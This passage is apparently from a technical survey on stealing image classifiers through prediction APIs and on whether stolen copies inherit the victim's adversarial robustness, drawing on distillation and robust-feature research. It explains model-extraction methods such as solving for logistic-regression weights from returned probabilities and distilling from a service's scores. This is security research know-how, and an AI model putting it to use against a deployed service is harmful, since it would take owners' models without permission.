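For conjunctions, nearby labels help far less. The 2022 paper by Gourdeau and colleagues gives a lower bound for conjunctions that can require some bits to be 1 and others to be 0, with clean inputs drawn uniformly from all strings. Suppose the victim answers 1 only when $2\rho$ particular bits all have their required values. A random string meets this condition with probability $2^{-2\rho}$, so the thief will nearly always get the answer 0, and each such answer rules out only one possible setting of those bits. An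 attacker who knows the required values can make the victim answer 1 with at most $\rho$ flips on at least half of all strings, because those strings already have half or more of the $2\rho$ bits right.

The resulting bound is exponential in the attack radius $\rho$. After $2^\rho$ random examples and $2^{\rho-1}$ label queries, the thief's expected exact-in-the-ball risk is still at least 15/256, or about 6%. With $\rho=20$, that is roughly a million examples and half a million queries. The bound holds for label queries at any distance from the examples, so the problem is hard even without restricting queries to nearby points.

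An oracle that returns counterexamples removes this difficulty if its radius equals the attacker's. The thief starts with a conjunction that requires each bit to be both 1 and 0, so it outputs 0 on every string. The thief submits this copy for each clean example in turn. Since the copy is always at least as strict as the victim, any counterexample must be a string where the victim outputs 1 and the copy outputs 0. The thief then deletes every requirement that the string violates. Each counterexample removes at least one requirement, and never one that the victim has. The copy starts with $2n$ requirements, so $m$ clean examples need at most $m+2n$ queries. For strings of 100 bits, this means at most 200 counterexamples, whatever the attack radius.

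Gourdeau gives a simpler comparison in her thesis. Suppose the victim outputs 1 on one hidden string and 0 on all others. If the strings have 100 bits and the hidden one lies within five flips of a clean example, it is one of about 79 million candidates. A thief who can only ask for labels has to try them more or less one by one. A thief with a counterexample oracle can submit a copy that always outputs 0 and get the hidden string back at once.

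Even with counterexamples, the expected number of queries can be infinite, as Gourdeau proves for linear classifiers on real-valued inputs. The oracle can keep returning points closer and closer to the boundary, each of which corrects the copy only slightly. She gets a finite bound by assuming that the attacker has limited precision, so that a counterexample counts only if the victim and the copy disagree throughout a small region around it.

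A prediction interface doesn't offer such an oracle. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) notes that a service returning only class labels matches the membership-query setting. A customer can't upload a copy and ask where it goes wrong within a given ball.

A thief can imitate the oracle to some extent. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest using an attack that searches for points where the two models disagree, and they describe the result as a form of adversarial training. Without querying the victim, the thief can perturb an input until the copy's answer changes. The thief then queries the victim on the perturbed input, so the queries are no longer clean. If the victim's answer is the same as on the original input, the thief has found a counterexample. This search misses points where the victim's answer changes and the copy's doesn't, such as the hidden string above,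 but this is less of a problem with a robust victim because such points are rare.

Some interfaces reveal more than labels. A service that has to explain its decisions may return a counterfactual, the closest input that would have received the other label. If the thief in the two-point example requests the victim's counterfactual for (1, 0), a service that uses Euclidean distance returns (0, 0). The boundary passes through (0, 0) and is perpendicular to the line between the two points, so it must be the vertical line $x_1=0$. Otto and colleagues prove that one such query always reveals the boundary of a linear model if the distance is differentiable. For non-differentiable distances, such as the largest change in any coordinate, their bound is $p+1$ queries in $p$ dimensions.

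*Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares the two kinds of access for more general classifiers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of ordinary inputs on which the thief allows the copy to be wrong, and $d$ a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. In the worst case, the number of queries grows like $d/\varepsilon$ with labels alone and like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the answers also indicate that the boundary is near. In experiments, counterfactuals reduced the number of queries by a factor of up to 200. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over ordinary inputs, these figures don't directly measure how well a thief could copy robustness.

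### When clean answers determine the whole model

These arguments all require at least two candidate victims that give the same answers on clean inputs but behave differently near those inputs. If the thief knows enough about the victim to rule out all but one candidate, clean queries are sufficient.

The simplest case is logistic regression, a linear model that returns a probability. For an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it computes $f(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+\beta)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Because $\sigma$ has an inverse, the thief can turn each probability into a linear equation in the unknown weights:

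$$w\cdot x+\beta=\sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)\big).$$

There are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ independent equations are necessary and sufficient to find them. The thief can choose all the inputs before seeing any answers, and ordinary inputs work as long as the equations are independent.

The independence of the queries matters, as the two-point example shows. Suppose the victim returns $\sigma(x_1)$, which is 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.269 at (−1, 0). The thief learns from these probabilities that $w_1=1$ and $\beta=0$, but learns nothing about $w_2$ because the second coordinate is zero in both queries. The fragile copy $\sigma(x_1+10x_2)$ gives the same two probabilities, so the scores alone do not distinguish it from the victim.

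Now suppose (1, 0.5) is also a clean input. The victim again returns 0.731, whereas the fragile model would return 0.998. The victim's output implies $w_2=0$, so three queries have identified it completely. Hard labels would not have been enough, because both models put all three points in the same classes.

A thief who gets the weights also gets the robustness. The distance to the boundary, $|w\cdot x+\beta|/\|w\|_1$, depends only on the weights and the input, so it is the same for the victim and the copy at every input. The thief doesn't have to perturb anything or train adversarially.

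The attack also works well in practice. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* tested it on logistic regressions for several standard datasets, where it took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the victims on all test inputs and, as a check on behaviour far from the clean data, on 10,000 points drawn at random from the whole input space. For a two-class linear model on images the size of CIFAR-10's, the same method would need 3,073 suitable images, fewer than the 5,000 that Li and colleagues' attacker had.

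For neural networks, the equations are nonlinear and the thief has to solve them approximately by training. The same paper describes an attack on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown weights. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the victim on 98.17% of test inputs but only 94.32% of random ones. With 11,125 queries, five for each weight, both figures exceeded 99.9%. ResNet-18, the network in Li and colleagues' main experiment, has roughly 11 million weights, about 5,000 times as many. Even near-perfect agreement on random points would not guarantee a robust copy, because an adversarial attack searches for the exceptions.

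## What a copy learns from the victim's labels

Many different copies can fit the same clean answers, as the robust and fragile copies do in the two-point example. Standard training usually produces a fragile one. The main explanation is that ordinary images contain many faint patterns that help with classification but are easy to tamper with.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple task with two equally common labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

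$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

When $p=0.95$, $d=100$ and $\eta=0.3$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 62% of the time. But the average of all 100 has mean $0.3y$ and standard deviation 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean. A classifier that uses this average is right on about 99.9% of clean inputs.

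An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift the weak features enough to move the average from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

In this setting, no classifier can have both near-perfect clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$, which is $19\delta$ when $p=0.95$. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%, however much data the classifier is trained on. After an attacker shifts the weak features, they have exactly the distribution that belongs to the other label, so the more a classifier gains from them on clean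 inputs, the more it loses under attack.

They also prove that standard training of a linear classifier (a soft-margin support vector machine) produces a fragile classifier, with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. The theorem requires the weak features to be slightly stronger than in this example ($\eta$ of at least 0.4 when $d=100$).

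### Replacing the true labels with the victim's

A thief trains on the victim's labels instead of the true ones. Tsipras and colleagues did not consider this case, so the following extension of their example is original reasoning rather than a published result.

Suppose adversarial training has given the victim the robust rule, so it labels each input with the sign of $x_1$. The strong feature now always matches the training label, while the average of the weak features matches it on about 94.9% of inputs. A copy that uses only the strong feature agrees with the victim everywhere and is just as robust, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Neither theorem applies any more, because the first bound becomes infinite at $p=1$ and the second theorem requires $p\le 0.975$.

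The thief still has to find that copy. When the victim is right, the strong feature and the weak average nearly always give the same label, so the query does little to show which one the victim uses. Almost all the evidence comes from the 5% of inputs where the victim is wrong, because there the strong feature matches the victim's answer while the weak average gives the true label.

Twenty distinct queries contain one such input on average, and there is a 36% chance that they contain none. Two hundred contain about 10, and 2,000 contain about 100.

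How the copy uses this evidence depends on the learner. Assume the copy is linear with no constant term, and training runs until it reaches the max-margin solution. The margin of a query is its label times the copy's score for it. The max-margin solution is the weight vector of fixed length that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Standard training of a linear model approaches this solution when some linear rule fits all the labels.

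The strong feature always equals the victim's label, so it adds the same amount to every margin. Suppose that some weighting of the weak features, of length 1, could by itself give every query a margin of at least $m>0$. The best mixture then has a smallest margin of

$$\max_{\theta}\,(\cos\theta+m\sin\theta)=\sqrt{1+m^2},$$

which is more than the strong feature achieves alone. The copy therefore uses the weak features too, with a weight of $m$ for every 1 on the strong feature. If no weighting of the weak features can fit all the labels, any weight on them lowers the smallest margin, and the copy drops them completely.

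With 100 weak features, the switch occurs at roughly 500 distinct queries under a standard approximation for high-dimensional data. The table gives approximate results for the three query counts.

| Distinct queries | Expected victim errors | Can the weak features fit every label? | Copy's accuracy when each feature can shift by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Yes | Near 0% |
| 200 | 10 | Yes | Near 0% |
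| 2,000 | 100 | No | 95% |

At 200 queries, a copy that relies on the weak features can still fit the victim's labels, including its 10 errors, by using random noise in those particular inputs. The copy therefore never has to stop relying on the weak features.

The result at 2,000 queries depends heavily on training for long enough. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent makes each one proportional to its feature's average product with the label, which is 1 for the strong feature and 0.27 for each of the 100 weak ones. The weak features together far outweigh the strong one at that point, so a copy that stopped training there would be fragile even with unlimited queries.

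The copy's robustness also depends on the loss function. Least-squares regression, which fits the score to the label, would find the strong feature exactly from 101 or more independent queries, because no other linear rule scores exactly +1 or −1 on every query. It would therefore produce a robust copy from the same 200 queries that produce a fragile max-margin copy.

A real thief is probably much further from the switch than these numbers suggest. The victim in the main experiment by Li, Xu and colleagues was wrong on about 17% of test images, so it should have mislabeled roughly 850 of the thief's 5,000 seed images, yet the copy was still fragile. A network with 11 million weights can fit 5,000 labels in many ways, whereas the linear copy had only 101 weights. The comparison is loose, since the victim's errors on photographs don't come from one clean feature. Distillation experiments have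 measured the role of a teacher's errors more directly.

### Published results on what training prefers

The closest published result is by Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their task, one feature determines the label perfectly. A second feature, the shortcut, is ten times larger and matches the label 90% of the time, and another 298 features are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples until it fitted every label, then tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. Accuracy was below 40%, even though the first feature still determined the label. The model had learned the shortcut and used noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut did not match the label.

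In the stealing example, the perfect feature corresponds to the one the victim uses, and the exceptions, which are the examples the shortcut gets wrong, correspond to the victim's errors. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough dimensions for each exception, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights. They also prove that a linear rule giving every example the same margin uses only the perfect feature, provided there are more examples than features. Loss functions they based on this idea reduced reliance on shortcuts in image and text tasks. This result is encouraging for a thief, but it doesn't test robustness to adversarial attacks.

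Similar theorems exist for small neural networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that an idealized form of gradient descent is biased toward fragile solutions in two-layer networks, even when robust ones exist. These solutions are fragile even around the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves, for clustered data, that the same bias that makes networks generalize well also makes them fragile. *Feature Averaging* (2024) traces the fragility to gradient descent's tendency to average features, much as the averaging classifier above does. None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on photographs.

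### Training on images with only robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the distinction between strong and weak features into a general account of adversarial examples. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change to the input:

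$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

In the example above, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 when changes of 0.6 are allowed. A weak feature's usefulness falls from 0.3 to −0.3, so it is useful but not robust. Using the victim's labels lowers a weak feature's usefulness only from 0.3 to 0.27, so a standard learner still benefits from using it.

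Ilyas and colleagues removed that reason by changing the images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Then they took a different, randomly chosen image, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the first image's label. Features that the robust network uses should still predict that label, while other features should come mostly from the random starting image and so not help predict it.

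They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. They limited the attacks by Euclidean length, and Li, Xu and colleagues also tested the smaller limit, 0.5.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
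| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training therefore doesn't by itself prevent robustness, since it produced a partly robust network once the images had changed. In the control, shown in the third row, the same procedure with an ordinary network's activations gave no robustness. Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images didn't merely encode the first network's weights.

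A thief can't follow this recipe through a prediction service, because building the images requires the robust network's hidden activations and their gradients with respect to the pixels, which the service doesn't return. A thief who already had another robust network could use that to build the images, but would have much less reason to steal one.

Tsipras and colleagues had found something similar with handwritten 5s and 7s. A linear classifier trained in the standard way on only the few pixels most strongly correlated with the label was more robust than an adversarially trained one. This method doesn't require a robust network, but it works only if robust features are separate inputs that one can keep or discard, which isn't true of the pixels in a photograph.

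### Challenges to the robust-features account

Later tests found less robustness in networks trained on these images. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, found that the gradients had nearly vanished. This made gradient-based attacks fail, but other attacks succeeded once the perturbations were large enough. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without the usual random crops and flips, which can make a large difference. (This is not the group behind the stealing experiments.) In their own tests, however, one such network still had only 14.35% accuracy under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, with pixel changes of at most 4/255.

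Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured 84.5% accuracy on clean images, 42.2% under PGD at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy at 8/255. Standard training on the right images can therefore produce robustness to small perturbations, but nobody in this line of work has shown that it does so at the usual limit of 8/255.

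Crawford and colleagues think that non-robust features come back during training. To check, they applied the image-building procedure to the new network's activations. The resulting images looked like those built from an ordinary network, which suggests that the new network had gone back to non-robust features. They argue that a dataset alone doesn't determine which features a network uses, because a network can combine many fragile patterns into one that looks robust. If so, even a thief with ideal images could end up with a fragile copy.

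Researchers also dispute whether non-robust features are real patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images so that an ordinary network would assign them a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test set when they chose the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when they always replaced each class with the same other class. The perturbations must therefore have carried something useful. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that faint robust cues explain part of the effect, at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in one case. Li, Wang and colleagues found that non-robust features were much less useful for methods that learn without labels, and regard these features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. That objection doesn't help a thief much, since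 copying a classifier means training with labels.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a network can be fragile without any non-robust features in the data. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of fragility.

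Nakkiran's result matters for stealing because a victim's errors can act as wrong labels when the copy is trained. In the extended Tsipras example, these errors were the main evidence for the robust rule. But a copy that hasn't learned the victim's rule can fit them only by memorising individual images, which may make it more fragile. If this is the main problem, early stopping should help, but Li, Xu and colleagues found that it helped very little, so memorised errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

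Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and a small change to one can disturb others. In small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed superposition, as it also did in ResNet-18. On this account, part of a victim's robustness comes from how it arranges its features internally, and a copy could learn to use the same features without arranging them the same way.

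## When the victim's scores on clean images carry robustness

Some networks trained only on clean images and a robust model's scores become robust too. The evidence comes from distillation, where the teacher corresponds to the victim and the student to the copy. In the best case, a student kept about nine tenths of its teacher's robust accuracy without any adversarial training, but other students trained in nearly the same way kept almost none.

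### Plain distillation from a robust teacher

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, took several robust teachers and trained students to match their probabilities on clean images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t_\theta(x),\,T^t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $S^t_\theta(x)$ and $T^t(x)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for image $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal. Both networks divide their logits by the temperature $t$ before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

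For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a temperature of 30 and made 200 passes over the images with random crops and flips. They trained the students without true labels or perturbed images. Most of the students used MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The robust accuracies are for 20-step PGD at the usual limit of 8/255.

| Teacher | Teacher's clean / robust accuracy | Student | Student's clean / robust accuracy |
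|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| Adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
| TRADES-trained WideResNet | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |
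| Adversarially trained WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 59.9% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

The ordinary teacher serves as a control. Its student had no robustness at all, so distillation as such doesn't make a network robust.

Both WideResNet teachers were more robust than the ResNet-18, yet their students were much less so. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet was also eight percentage points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, although it had learned only from that teacher's scores. It must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 8% of the test images.

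A likely explanation is that the WideResNet had nearly memorised its training images. Its scores on them would then have been close to the true labels, so training the student on those scores would have been nearly the same as ordinary training. The student's accuracy of 92.49% is about what a MobileNetV2 gets when trained on the labels themselves.

On CIFAR-100, the student reached only 25.54% clean accuracy. Giving the true labels 5% of the weight in the loss raised this to 75.94%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.02%. The positive results are therefore all from CIFAR-10.

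Where plain distillation works, it takes much less computation than adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues distilled a MobileNetV2 in 5.13 hours on one graphics card, while adversarial training of the same network took 41.09 hours. A thief in the same position would save most of that computation, but the attack of Li and colleagues does not save computation per image.

These figures are open to doubt, partly because they rest on a single attack. Defensive distillation, an older method, seemed to make networks robust, but it only hid the gradients that attackers follow, and stronger attacks broke it. A later study repeated plain distillation from a robust teacher and tested the students with stronger attacks.

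### Early and late teachers

In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) distilled one ResNet-18 into another using 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images. They attacked the students with the first two of AutoAttack's four attacks and confirmed on a few models that the full suite gave similar results. In their main experiment, the teacher had 41.5% robust accuracy and the student 30.4%. The student therefore did inherit robustness, although the drop from teacher to student was larger than in the PGD figures of Goldblum and colleagues.

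The student's robustness depended heavily on how long the teacher had trained. Seguin and colleagues saved copies of the teacher at various points in its 200 passes of adversarial training and distilled a student from each. The copy saved after 20 passes produced a student with nearly 40% robust accuracy. The finished teacher produced one with 0%, even though the teacher itself was still robust.

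They explain this with the logit gap, the difference between the largest logit and the next largest. Early in adversarial training, the gaps are small, and the teacher spreads its probability over several classes. After about 100 passes, the gaps on the training images grow until they look like those of an ordinary network, while the gaps on test images stay small. At that stage, the teacher still behaves like a robust network on new images, but the student learns only from its outputs on the training images, where this behaviour no longer shows.

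The same effect may explain why Goldblum and colleagues' teachers differed. The ResNet-18 that taught well had 76.54% clean accuracy, close to the 74.0% of the 40-pass teacher in Seguin and colleagues' main experiment. The adversarially trained WideResNet behaved more like a late teacher. But this is a guess based on a few accuracy figures, since nobody published its logit gaps.

The finding partly favors a thief. A deployed victim may well be a late checkpoint, but a thief without its training images must query it with other images, on which the gaps should be small. The thief might therefore get more informative scores from a late victim than the owner would get by distilling the same model on its training set. Seguin and colleagues did not test this.

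### Logits, probabilities and temperature

Seguin and colleagues also found that the student's robustness depends on how it matches the teacher's scores. Most of their students minimized the absolute difference between their own logits and the teacher's, rather than the divergence between probabilities. With a teacher saved after 100 passes, the choice between the two changed robust accuracy by 25 percentage points.

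Suppose, for example, that the teacher's logits for three classes are 4, 2 and 0. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A student can get close to these while fitting the last two classes poorly, because most of the probability is on the first. At a temperature of 30, the probabilities become 0.356, 0.333 and 0.311. The gap between the second and third classes is now almost as large as the gap between the first and second, so an error in either adds about the same amount to the student's loss.

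In general, with $N$ classes, logits $z_i$ and a high temperature,

$$p_i \approx \frac1N + \frac{z_i-\bar z}{Nt},$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. Matching probabilities at a high temperature therefore comes close to matching the logits themselves, apart from a constant added to all of them.

Temperature made only a small difference with Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 teacher. Their MobileNetV2 student had 35.44% robust accuracy at a temperature of 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at temperatures from 10 to 100. Temperature seems to matter more when the teacher's logit gaps are large, as they are late in training, because ordinary probabilities then reveal little beyond the top class.

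A thief can compute all the differences between logits from exact probabilities, because $\log p_i-\log p_j=z_i-z_j$ for any two classes. The service therefore doesn't need to return logits. Rounding destroys some of this information, since a probability of 0.0001 reported as 0.00 has no usable logarithm.

### Which parts of the scores carry robustness

Seguin and colleagues next tested which parts of the teacher's logits mattered by altering the logits before training the student on them. They used the 40-pass teacher and one fixed set of logits for each image.

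| Logits given to the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Top class kept, the rest shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Top class kept, the rest shuffled, teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values, classes ordered by an ordinary network | 87.86% | 0.00% |

Shuffling leaves the top class, its logit and the set of other values intact, but removes the information about which wrong classes the teacher scored highly. This cut the student's robust accuracy by more than half. Keeping the top three classes in place preserved almost 80% of the full robustness, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%.

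Returning only the top few scores might therefore not protect a service much. The researchers got similar results when they averaged the remaining logits instead of shuffling them, and a thief could imitate this averaging by spreading the leftover probability evenly among the other classes.

The 13.3% that remained after shuffling could have come from the teacher's confidence in each image or from the images it got wrong. To find out which, the researchers took the 19.6% of training images that the teacher misclassified and swapped the logits of its chosen class and the true class. This kept the teacher's confidence for every image but removed its mistakes. The student's robustness almost disappeared, so confidence alone evidently transfers almost none of it.

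This fits the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones, where a copy trained on hard labels learned the victim's rule almost entirely from the victim's errors. An ordinary network can use faint patterns to recognise a deer that a robust victim misclassifies as a horse. Those patterns don't help a copy trained to label the image "horse", so it has to learn the features that led the victim to that label.

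Seguin and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this reading. Images to which the robust network gave similar logits tended to share colours and shapes, while images to which an ordinary network gave similar logits mostly shared only a class. The teacher's mistakes therefore differ from the random wrong labels in Nakkiran's experiment, which a network could fit only by memorising them.

Goldblum and colleagues found the same effect when they mixed true labels into the loss. The student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 28.36% with 1% of the weight on the true labels, to 9.65% with 5%, and to 2.73% with 50%. Clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to about 92% over the same range. True labels help the student correct its teacher's errors, but in doing so it seems to pick up the fragile patterns that the teacher had learned to ignore. This problem affects engineers more than thieves, who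 usually have no true labels.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the experiment changed two things at once. Seguin and colleagues kept the robust teacher's logit values but assigned them to classes in the order an ordinary network would choose. This reordered the unlikely classes, but it also removed the teacher's mistakes, because an ordinary network's top class on a training image is almost always the true one. Removing the mistakes was enough to destroy robustness in the row above, so the total loss here doesn't establish that the order of the unlikely classes is essential. Correcting the mistakes while leaving all the other logits in place would show how much the order contributes by itself.

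Seguin and colleagues ranked the test images of each class by each network's confidence and found that the order differs considerably between robust and ordinary networks. Two robust networks placed only about 1.1% of images more than half the ranking apart, compared with 11.8% for a robust and an ordinary network. Robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. The scores thus reflect something robust networks have in common, and a student can learn from it without seeing a perturbed image.

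### Matching the teacher's gradients

Scores on clean images still leave the student free to behave differently just beside them. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, make this point about distillation and propose to match slopes as well as values. Their method, KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment), adds a penalty to the usual distillation loss:

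$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x L\big(S(x),y\big)-\nabla_x L\big(T(x),y\big)\big\|_2$$

The two gradients describe how the student's and the teacher's losses change with each pixel of $x$, given the true label $y$. The penalty is zero when the gradients are equal.

On CIFAR-10, with a TRADES-trained WideResNet as the teacher and a MobileNetV2 as the student, gradient matching raised the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 5.97% to 17.81%. Clean accuracy was about 93% either way. On ImageNet, with a robust ResNet-50 as the teacher and a ResNet-18 as the student, the method raised robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% for perturbations of at most 0.003 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (less than 1/255), though clean accuracy fell from 66.3% to 54.2%. But at 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the student's robust accuracy was only 9.2%, compared with 49.0% for its teacher.

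Shao and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their general conclusion that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. Their standard distillation gave the true labels half the weight, which Goldblum and colleagues had shown to be very harmful. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled a TRADES-trained WideResNet with nearly identical accuracies into a MobileNetV2, without using any true labels. Their student reached 21.69% robust accuracy, more than the student trained with gradient matching, although its clean accuracy was lower at 85.6%. KDIGA's advantage in this case is that it keeps some robustness together with high clean accuracy.

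Part of the gain may come from the gradient penalty rather than the teacher. Shao and colleagues also tried an ordinary vision transformer as the teacher. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.003, it had 6.0% robust accuracy, while its ResNet-18 student had 25.0%. The penalty probably makes the student's responses smoother even when the teacher has little robustness to transfer.

The paper also gives a proof that the student will be at least as robust as its teacher if it matches the teacher perfectly and both networks are linear throughout the perturbation ball. The proof has a gap when there are more than two classes. The penalty compares the two networks' loss gradients, each of which is a weighted combination of the gradients of the individual logits. These combinations can match even when the individual gradients differ, because errors in different classes can cancel. The evidence that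 these students are robust therefore comes from experiments rather than the proof.

A prediction service doesn't return gradients. If it returns precise scores, a thief could estimate a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but this takes 3,072 extra queries per CIFAR-10 image, or about 154 million for 50,000 images. None of these extra queries would be clean, because each uses an altered image.

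### Why the stolen copies did worse

The distillation runs below had a lot in common with the stealing experiment of Li and colleagues. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18s, the dataset was CIFAR-10, and the student trained on the teacher's scores for clean images. However, the results were very different.

| | Goldblum and colleagues | Seguin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
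| Images | Full training set of 50,000 | 45,000 training images | 5,000 images new to the victim |
| Scores matched | Probabilities at temperature 30 | Logits | Probabilities |
| Student's pre-training | None | None | Ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Teacher's clean accuracy | 76.54% | 74.0% | 82.92% |
| Student's robust accuracy | 40.13% (20-step PGD) | 30.4% (two AutoAttack attacks) | 1.80% (20-step PGD), 0.36% (AutoAttack) |

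The distillation students lost their robustness when the teacher's scores became too confident, so the uncertainty of a robust victim's scores, which Li and colleagues blamed, is probably not the problem. Separate tests also make it unlikely that some of the differences in the table are the main cause. Goldblum and colleagues measured 35.44% at a temperature of 1, so temperature alone can't explain a fall to almost zero, at least with a teacher like theirs.

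The number of queries per image can't explain it either. When Goldblum and colleagues left out the random crops and flips, the student was trained on one set of scores per image and still reached 32.05% robust accuracy. That requires 50,000 queries, a twentieth of the thief's maximum budget. Crops and flips raised robust accuracy by about six points, to 38.21%. Adding adversarial examples made for the teacher raised it only to 38.33%, so even queries outside the clean images helped very little in that set-up.

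The victim's training time is a more serious candidate explanation, because it can reduce the student's robustness to zero. But Seguin and colleagues measured this effect on training images, and they attribute it to large logit gaps that appear only on those images. The thief's images were new to the victim, so their explanation doesn't carry over directly. Testing whether it applies would require stealing from early and late checkpoints using unseen images.

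Three differences remain that none of these experiments tested separately for clean queries: the number of distinct images, whether they came from the victim's training set, and the copy's pre-training. Li and colleagues did test pre-training for their boundary-query attack, where leaving it out lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.20% to 20.72%. But pre-training could hurt a clean-query copy, which starts with an ordinary network's fragile features and has little in its training to change them. Shao and colleagues showed that a model with such a start can still become more robust. By matching gradients, they raised an ordinary pre-trained vision transformer's accuracy under PGD from 24.6% to 50.4% at a perturbation limit of 0.003. A thief who has only the victim's scores must use a weaker method.

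The number of images seems the most likely cause. The victim's mistakes may be an important source of information, and the thief had roughly 850 of them to learn from, while the student in Seguin and colleagues' experiment had about 8,800. A large network can also fit the scores of 5,000 images in many more ways than those of 50,000. This argument is only circumstantial, because the images also differed in origin.

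*Careful What You Wish For* comes closest to the missing case of many unfamiliar images, but its test probably didn't attack the copies directly. The paper also suggests that the copies are robust for reasons related to defensive distillation, and the way that defence failed is a reason to doubt their robustness.

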